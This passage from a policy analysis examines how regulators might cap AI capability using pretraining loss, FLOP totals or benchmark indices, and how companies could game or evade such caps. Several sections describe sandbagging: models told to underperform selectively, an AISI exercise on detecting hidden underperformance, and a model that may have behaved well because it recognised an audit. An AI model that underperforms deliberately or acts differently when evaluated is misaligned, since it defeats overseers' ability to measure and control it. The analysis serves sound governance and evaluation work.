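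The size of the gap depends partly on which benchmarks the index includes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* says its benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which are the skills developers have trained most heavily with reinforcement learning. An index with more tests of general knowledge might have put GPT-4.5 closer to o3.

Kaplan's examples also come from the period least favourable to loss as a measure. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's curve that, apart from GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. Loss and AECI agree much more closely for Anthropic's recent models. Between Fable 5 in June 2026 and the strongest internal model in November, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and AECI rose from 169.9 to 186.3. In one small reversal, Opus 5.5 has a higher loss than an internal model from August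 (0.243 against 0.238) but scores 1.6 points higher on AECI, well within the index's margin of error.

Loss therefore seems to rank models fairly well if they had similar post-training, and badly if they did not. A limit meant to last a year or more would have to cover models with different post-training. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, which came out 14 months apart, have similar losses. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, 24 points more than GPT-4.5. Some of that gain comes from using more compute per answer, which loss also leaves out.

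### Why a loss limit could lead to heavier reinforcement learning

Kaplan expects companies that have reached a loss limit to choose smaller and cheaper pretrained models and then apply very intensive reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning after pretraining can produce large gains. DeepSeek R1-Zero, an experimental model that received no other training after pretraining, solved 10% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps. Epoch AI estimates that those steps used only a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

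机器之心 reports that Kaplan also thinks companies might put next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. The model would then keep improving at prediction after the regulator had measured its loss. To prevent this, a rule could treat all next-token prediction training as pretraining, whenever it happens.

Kaplan's claim that this shift would make models less safe has some support from Anthropic's automated alignment audits. The company compared four models that had gone through post-training at the same time. A lower score means less misaligned behaviour:

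| Model, from smallest to largest | Audit score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan takes this as a sign that stronger pretrained models learn more general lessons from alignment training. But he calls the evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness that it was being evaluated, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. The comparison varies the size of the pretrained model, not the amount of reinforcement learning. It suggests that smaller models are harder to align, but not what would happen if a company gave the same model ten times as much reinforcement learning. Kaplan relies on Anthropic's experience with faulty training environments for that part of the argument.

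### Adding reasoning FLOP to pretraining FLOP

Raw FLOP limits that include post-training usually add its compute to the total. Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers object that a FLOP of reasoning training can raise capability far more than a FLOP of pretraining. In their comparison of GPT-4o with o1, less than 10% more training compute raised the score on a set of hard mathematics problems from 50% to 95%. They think the same compute would have made almost no difference if OpenAI had used it for more pretraining.

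AECI scores give a rough idea of how much a raw FLOP total can understate effective compute. The step from GPT-4o to o1 added 15.5 points, which corresponds to 11× to 35× as much compute. A raw total would rise by only 10%, and 10% more ordinary training compute should add about half a point.

A regulator who corrected the total by giving reasoning training a higher weight would soon have to revise that weight. To match the scores in this example, each FLOP of reasoning training would have to count as roughly 100 to 350 FLOP of pretraining. But each extra FLOP will probably add less as the total grows, and when the article appeared in 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. Part of o1's gain also came from thinking for longer before it answered, which is not training.

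The total may also omit a lot of compute that developers use to prepare for training. Reinforcement learning often relies on separate reward models to grade answers, and companies may generate millions of answers to train those reward models. Developers also use models to write training text, which took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU AI Act counts this compute, but the Biden administration's executive order on AI, now revoked, did not. Newer methods are harder to classify. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2 was trained in practice environments where other models had created the tasks, tools and grading rules.

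### Early estimates of post-training gains

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first broad attempt to express post-training gains in compute, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They took published results for each technique and looked for a larger model that, without the technique, did no better than a smaller model with it. Dividing the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's gave a minimum value for the gain.

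One of their examples is Toolformer, a language model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its base model took 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train and GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23, yet Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. The gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to more than 20× the training compute. Learning to use the tools took only about 10^19 FLOP.

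| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of pretraining | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20× on facts, mathematics and dates; none in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | More than 9× on many tests | None | 10× |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a second model | More than 26× on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |
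| Training on a stronger model's explanations | About 10× on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT, trained on human preferences | More than 3,900× at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques gave a gain of more than 5×, and the extra training usually took less than 1% of the original compute. A raw FLOP limit would hardly have reflected these gains, and neither would a loss limit, even for a technique that improves prediction. In one of the reviewed studies, researchers gave pretrained models a database of text to consult while predicting. On one data set, a model with 172 million parameters then did better than an ordinary model with 7.5 billion, a gain of 43×, although the database barely helped on two others. A regulator that measured loss at the end of pretraining would have missed this gain because the database was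 added later.

These figures measure gains on particular tests and are weak evidence of general capability. InstructGPT shows how widely the figures can differ for a single technique. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any individual estimate, and they could not assign a value when a technique gave a model an entirely new ability, such as running chemistry experiments with a robot. They also did not know how the gains would combine or change in larger models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which includes post-training in its estimate of effective compute, notes that nearly all the techniques studied date from 2022 and 2023, so the historical record is short.

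The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 is a better basis for a rule because it uses an index of many tests. Based on the public scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the difference is equivalent to about 21× in compute, or 13× to 70× depending on which family of Llama models supplies the conversion rate. That range overlaps with the 11× to 35× from AECI. Both calculations use conversion rates from much weaker models, so they show that the gain was large but not its exact size.

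### Gains after a model has been approved

A regulator can only test the version of a model that exists at the time. Later, the developer may fine-tune it again or connect it to better tools. Claude Code, for example, gives Claude access to files and other software, which makes it a much more capable programmer without further training. Outsiders can make such improvements too. Davidson and colleagues warn that many more people can afford to extend a frontier model's capabilities through post-training than can afford to train one.

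They suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures apply at a lower level of capability than the one that looks dangerous. For a cap in index points, the buffer could be the expected later gain converted into points:

| Expected gain after approval | Buffer at 10 points per tenfold compute | Buffer at 15 points per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 7 points | 10.5 points |
| 20× | 13 points | 19.5 points |

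With an index limit of 160 and an expected gain of 5×, a developer could get approval only for models that scored below about 150 to 153. This buffer of 7 to 10 points would be a significant burden for developers, since it equals six to nine months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. It could be smaller if the gains in the 2023 review apply mainly to individual tests.

Re-testing would reduce the need for a large buffer. The rule could require new tests whenever a model receives further training or a major new tool, and at fixed intervals, because small changes can add up. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy had a similar six-month rule. If a model exceeded the limit, the company would have to withdraw the improvement or restrict access.

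This works only while the developer controls the model. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), anyone can copy and modify it, and the developer can't withdraw it if it later fails a test. Open-weight models would therefore need a larger buffer, based on what skilled outsiders could add over several years.

### A small model distilled from a larger one

Distillation makes it hard to say how much compute went into a model. Epoch AI and writers at DeepMind divide the total into three parts: training the teacher, running it to generate training data for the student, and training the student. Most rules count only the last. Suppose the three parts take 5 × 10^25, 2 × 10^24 and 10^24 FLOP. The student's official total would be 10^24 FLOP, although the whole process took 5.3 × 10^25.

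A rule that counted all of the teacher's training compute would add the same 5 × 10^25 FLOP to a student that learned from a few thousand of the teacher's answers as to one that learned entirely from the teacher. To avoid this, the rule would have to exempt students that used less than some amount of teacher material, and a developer could stay just below that amount. The rule would also be hard to apply when the teacher belonged to another company that kept its training compute secret.

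A benchmark index captures the gains from distillation without this accounting, because testers can score the student model directly. Pretraining loss also captures them if the student learns from the teacher during pretraining. If the distillation happens in post-training, the student can become much more capable with no change in its pretraining loss.

Under a fixed ceiling on capability, distillation alone should do little harm, since a student model rarely surpasses its teacher. But the ceiling must also apply to the teacher, even if the company never releases it. Meta, for example, trained its smaller Llama 4 models with help from a larger one, Behemoth. If the rule covered only released models, a company could keep a teacher above the limit and sell student models just below it. The student would also need testing after any reinforcement learning of its own, which could take it beyond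 what it learned from the teacher.

A limit on growth in effective compute has to specify whether it applies to every company or only to the frontier. A company that is well behind could distil a competitor's model and raise its effective compute tenfold in a few months without producing a model more capable than existing ones. A limit on every company would prohibit this, while a limit on the frontier would allow it. The choice depends on whether regulators want only to slow the most advanced models or also to limit how many companies can build them.

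Distilled models should not serve as reference models either, because a regulator that used them would underestimate how much compute an ordinary training run needs to reach a given score.

### Scores that depend on compute per answer

A model can often score higher by reasoning for longer, or by producing many answers and choosing the best. Its score therefore depends on the test settings, so Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-5 as "high" and Claude Opus 4.5 as "32k thinking". Five of the nine models that set records on the index between June 2025 and June 2026 were OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more compute per answer.

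The effect at the top settings is uneven. GPT-5 Pro scores only 0.3 points more than GPT-5 at its high setting. GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155.1 and GPT-5.2 at its extra-high setting scores 152.0, although these scores come from separate Epoch AI listings and their uncertainty ranges overlap. A difference of 3 points would correspond to a 1.6× to 2× difference in effective compute, enough to determine whether a model near the limit was legal.

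The rule would have to set a standard inference budget, the compute a model may use for each question. Tokens are the simplest unit, but they favour large models. Producing one token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter used, so with the same number of tokens, a model using 10^12 parameters gets ten times as much compute as one using 10^11. A budget in FLOP would give both models the same compute, but companies would have to tell the regulator how large their models were. A budget in dollars would match what a user could afford and automatically allow more computation as prices fell. It would also make the score depend on what each company charges.

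The budget also has to suit the risk. Most users would never pay for a hundred attempts at a question, but a criminal group looking for one serious software vulnerability might. Testing every model at a modest budget would allow fair comparisons between companies, while the legal limit could apply to the score at a much larger one. Testing at several budgets would show whether the model was still improving at the largest. If it was, the measured score would understate what a well-funded user could get from the model, and the regulator would need to raise the budget or add a buffer.

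Tools and prompts need the same treatment. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that the scores it took from outside sources were generally not produced with the same supporting software for every model. A standard set of tools would make scores comparable but could underrate a model trained to work with different tools. The developer could therefore also submit a score from its best set-up, and the higher of the two would count towards the limit.

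## Gaming and verification

AI companies normally want their models to score as high as possible, because customers and investors compare the results. Under a cap, a company close to the limit gains by making its model look weaker than it is, and slightly overstating the model's loss would hide much of its effective compute. For example, if the loss floor is 0.30, α is 0.05, and a company reports a loss of 0.722 for a model whose true loss is 0.70, the model would appear to have about a third of its real effective compute. The 0.022 difference is roughly a year's progress for OpenAI at its pace before 2026.

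If a cap limits growth in effective compute to one doubling a year, a company also gains by overstating its starting level, since every later allowance depends on it.

### Making a loss figure worse

According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a hard limit on loss would distort ordinary technical decisions even if companies didn't set out to cheat. A company choosing between two training methods that lead to equally good finished products would have a reason to pick the one with the worse loss. It would lose almost nothing by doing so, because neither its customers nor its staff care about the loss figure itself. To lower its score on a capability index, by contrast, the company would have to sell a worse product or misreport the score, and he thinks auditors would catch misreporting more easily.

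Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example. A company could surely build an extremely capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text would make its average loss infinite. An auditor who checked the loss on each token would spot this at once, because the infinite loss would come from only a few tokens. Larsen and colleagues expect that subtler versions exist.

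In other cases it may be unclear whether a company is gaming the measure. Reporting loss per byte deals with ordinary differences between tokenisers, but an auditor would still have to decide whether an unusual tokeniser had a legitimate purpose. A company might also change its training objective, so that the model learns to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps in a text. The model's score at predicting the next token would then be a weaker measure of its ability. Developers have good reasons to try such methods. DeepSeek, for example, trained DeepSeek-V3 with multi-token prediction to improve the model.

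Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Stein-Perlman said a company could surely raise perplexity easily while barely harming the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that a company could trivially sabotage its result on a given data set, but he considers most other metrics easier to game. This is a reason to test on text the company has not seen, although secrecy would not help if a training method worsened loss on all text. Larsen and colleagues still prefer a loss limit to a promise to write a convincing safety case, because a limit is at least a concrete number.

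They suggest that technical auditors read the training code and data and, if necessary, train the model further to draw out abilities the company has hidden. Before measuring loss, a regulator could give every model the same brief period of ordinary next-token training, which would remove much of the effect of an unusual training objective. But Larsen and colleagues warn that some training data could worsen a model's perplexity in a way that is hard to undo.

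### Deliberately low benchmark scores

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Benchmark scores also depend on how testers phrase the questions, what context they provide and how they let the model reason. A strong model can score low because testers handled it badly, so a low score is poor evidence that a capability is absent.

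The study also warns that the model a company submits for testing may differ from the one it deploys. This weakens Kaplan's argument that a low index score is bad for business, since customers would never use the weakened version. The argument is weaker still for an internal model, which has no customers. To guard against substitution, an inspector could choose the model from the company's own servers and record a digital fingerprint of its weights to compare later with the version in use.

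A model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge. In a 2024 study that Erben and colleagues cite, van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. The models did so while still doing well on general tests. This showed that models could underperform selectively when told to, but not that they would choose to. If a model did choose to, an auditor reading the training code might find nothing, because nobody would have written an instruction to underperform.

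An index offers one check for deliberate underperformance, because its formula predicts a score for every benchmark. A model with an ECI of 160 should score about 96% on ARC-AGI, so a score of 60% would give an auditor reason to investigate. The gap might be innocent, since models have different strengths and weaknesses. The check would also miss a model that underperformed evenly on every benchmark.

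Regulators can also keep their test questions secret and replace them often. A developer that doesn't know the questions can't train a model to fail only those. It would have to weaken the model across a whole subject, which customers would be more likely to notice. Secrecy helps less if the model can tell when it is being tested, so the questions would also have to resemble ordinary work.

### Whether evaluators can recover hidden ability

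The UK AI Security Institute tested whether deliberate underperformance can be detected in an exercise it published in December 2025. One team trained five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internal workings and trained them further, but could not reliably tell which ones were underperforming. Questioning failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one.

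Further training worked much better as a correction. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the underperforming models' full ability. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming.

A regulator could enforce a cap despite that ambiguity, because it needs to know what the model can do and does not have to prove intent. It could give every model the same extra training and apply the limit to the resulting score. This would leave an honest developer slightly less room under the limit, but if brief training raises a model's score, a thief or a customer with fine-tuning access could probably raise it too.

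People had trained the models in the exercise to underperform, and a frontier model that deliberately underperformed without such training might be harder to correct. The remedy also needs correct demonstrations, which evaluators may not have for tasks that few or no humans can do. And it requires permission to train the company's model, which is much deeper access than asking it questions.

### Forecasting a run before it starts

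A developer plans its FLOP before training begins, but learns a model's loss only during the run and its final score only after post-training. The times in this table come from Erben and colleagues, who set out when a developer can estimate a run's compute:

| Stage | When | Raw compute | Pretraining loss | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3 to 12 months before training | Very uncertain | Unknown | Unknown |
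| Designing the model | 1 to 3 months before | Rough estimate | Rough guess | Unknown |
| Small trial runs | 2 to 6 weeks before | Better estimate | Forecast from the trials | Rough forecast |
| Committing the chips | Up to 2 weeks before | Reliable estimate | Forecast | Rough forecast |
| Training | Typically 2 to 6 months | Measured as it accumulates | Measured at intervals | Partial results |
| After pretraining | | Final figure for pretraining | Final figure | Known once post-training ends |

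Erben and colleagues recommend that companies notify the EU when they commit the chips. The estimate is reliable by then and the company has not yet used most of the compute, though the regulator gets at most two weeks to prepare.

A regulator could license a run under a loss limit at the same stage, using a forecast. Suppose the limit is 0.70 and a developer plans a run of 10^26 FLOP. It first trains three small models with the same recipe:

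| Training compute | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.966 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.893 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.829 |
| 10^26 FLOP (forecast) | 0.720 |

With a floor of 0.30, these results fit a curve with α = 0.05, which gives the forecast in the last row. The final loss would be 0.730 if the true exponent were 0.045 and 0.710 if it were 0.055, and the developer would still be within the limit in either case. The trials use about 1% of the full run's compute.

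OpenAI made a forecast of this kind for GPT-4. It trained smaller models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used them to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code. It made the prediction shortly after the full run started, without using any of that run's results. OpenAI also predicted the pass rate on part of a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, but reported that some abilities remained hard to predict.

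Companies still make such forecasts. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's staff saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model during their recent assessment. The public can't judge how accurate those forecasts are because Anthropic redacted the details.

Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss. Researchers used small models to predict the scores of open models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their predictions came within 2 points on four tests but missed by an average of 6.9 points on four others. Scores on the harder-to-predict tests also fluctuated from one stage of training to the next. These were pretrained models, and reinforcement learning adds more uncertainty. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that governments were basing their AI laws on the growth of pretraining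 just as companies were turning to other methods, such as reasoning at the time of use. A licence based on a loss forecast would also fail to account for those methods.

A developer could also cheat on the forecast by training its small models badly, so that the curve predicted a worse loss than the full run would reach. An inspector would expose this by measuring the loss of checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model that the developer would save at regular intervals. Loss keeps falling until the end of a run, so the inspector would compare each checkpoint with the small models at the same stage of their training. If the loss was well below the forecast, the developer would have to pause training and submit a new forecast. If the loss reached the limit, the run would end.

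Erben and colleagues mention a related idea, in which a regulator asks developers to predict their models' test results and imposes extra requirements on those who predict badly. Under a cap, this would give developers a reason to forecast honestly. They also note that companies may move towards updating models continuously, without separate training runs. There would then be no single moment to issue a licence, and the regulator would have to measure the model on fixed dates.

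### Checking compute from outside

Outsiders have more ways to check raw compute than to check loss or benchmark scores. To verify a run that a company has declared, Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator compare an estimate of compute based on the company's hardware with one based on the model's parameter count, then add a third based on electricity use. The first two can differ by a factor of 2 even when the report is honest, but a gap of more than a factor of 10 would suggest a false report. However, the company supplies most of these numbers, so it could falsify them carefully enough to make the estimates agree.

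Cloud providers are a more independent source. Their billing and performance records show how many chips a customer had, for how long, and whether the chips were connected by the high-speed links that a large training run requires. These records give only an upper bound on the size of a run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. A company can also split its work between providers or own its data centres. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other countries' help to get the records.

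Finding runs that nobody has declared is harder. Erben and colleagues describe several methods:

- Cloud providers could check the identity of large customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering.
- Governments could map large clusters using company announcements, chip sales, satellite images and electricity use.
- Employees could report violations, with legal protection against retaliation.
- Chips could log their own activity for inspectors, although the technology was not ready when the study appeared in 2025.

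The mapping works only for clusters above some size. The Biden administration's executive order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed of more than 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, such a cluster would complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about three days. A cluster a tenth as fast could complete the same run in about a month, but its owner would not have had to report it.

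Erben and colleagues also propose using scaling laws in reverse, to estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Anthropic's disclosure shows how this method could mislead. A regulator who judged by performance could easily have concluded, wrongly, that most of the 2026 Claude models had passed 10^26 FLOP, because good algorithms can raise scores as much as a large hidden training run.

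For loss and benchmark scores, an inspector needs access to the model itself:

| | Raw compute | Pretraining loss | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an outsider can check alone | Chip sales, large clusters and, with legal powers, cloud records | Very little, because companies rarely release the pretrained model | Scores of released models |
| What needs inside access | Exact logs of each run | The pretrained model, code and data | Unreleased models and permission to train them |
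| Main way to cheat | Hiding or splitting runs | Making the figure worse | Underperforming or substituting a model |

Access to compute logs would still be useful under a loss or benchmark limit, because an inspector can't test a model without knowing that it exists. The records that Larsen and Dean want companies to keep under their proposal could help inspectors find these models.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

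METR's study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is an example of inside access. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and received no payment. They saw data including pretraining and reinforcement learning metrics, training compute and the scores of internal models. A regulator would need nearly all of this data to enforce a cap on effective compute.

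METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. The public can't properly check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, which are close to what a regulator would use to calculate the compute multiplier.

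Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern even for people who want AI to slow down, since publishing better training methods would help every competitor. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that information. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing, but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

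Small differences between public and private figures can matter near a limit. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97. If there had been a legal limit of 2, the public statement would have suggested that Anthropic was clearly below it, when the evidence could barely settle the question.

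METR's access also depended on Anthropic's consent. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An inspector enforcing a cap would need a legal right to enter, so that a company could not end an investigation by withdrawing consent. Governments can already compel some disclosure. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to read the full report and supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

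Companies have less reason to keep a loss figure secret than the methods behind it. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses despite the competition, and Anthropic published its own curve four days after Mowshowitz called on it to do so. A rival can learn from such a curve how far ahead a company is, but not how it got there. The rival would learn much more from code, data and results from trial runs. A regulator could therefore publish each company's loss and keep the supporting evidence confidential.

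### Who would own the reference models and tests

Each company currently controls its own test. OpenAI's test uses text from its private codebase, which it can hardly share with competitors, and outsiders can't confirm that the text stayed out of the training data. Anthropic's index includes benchmarks that outsiders can't see. Both tests are fine for research, but neither could support a common limit unless someone else took control of it.

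The owner of a shared data set, such as the third party that Larsen and colleagues suggest, would have to keep the text secret and still run the test. If the owner sent the text to the companies, they could train on it or learn how to make their models do badly on it. If the companies sent their models to the owner, the owner would hold a collection of the most valuable weights in the world and would need enough security to protect them. It would be safer for inspectors to take the text to each company, run the test on isolated machines and replace the text afterwards.

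An effective compute limit also needs an owner for the reference models, because companies would be tempted to tune the reference recipe too well. If better tuning halves the compute the recipe needs to match a new model, it also halves that model's effective compute.

A public body could avoid this conflict by training the reference models itself from a published recipe. It would need its own large cluster and skilled staff, and it would have to learn companies' recent methods to keep the reference close to the frontier. Publishing the recipe would then reveal those methods. If the body kept the recipe secret, a company that exceeded the limit couldn't check the calculation. With a loss limit, the body would only have to manage the text and the rules for testing.
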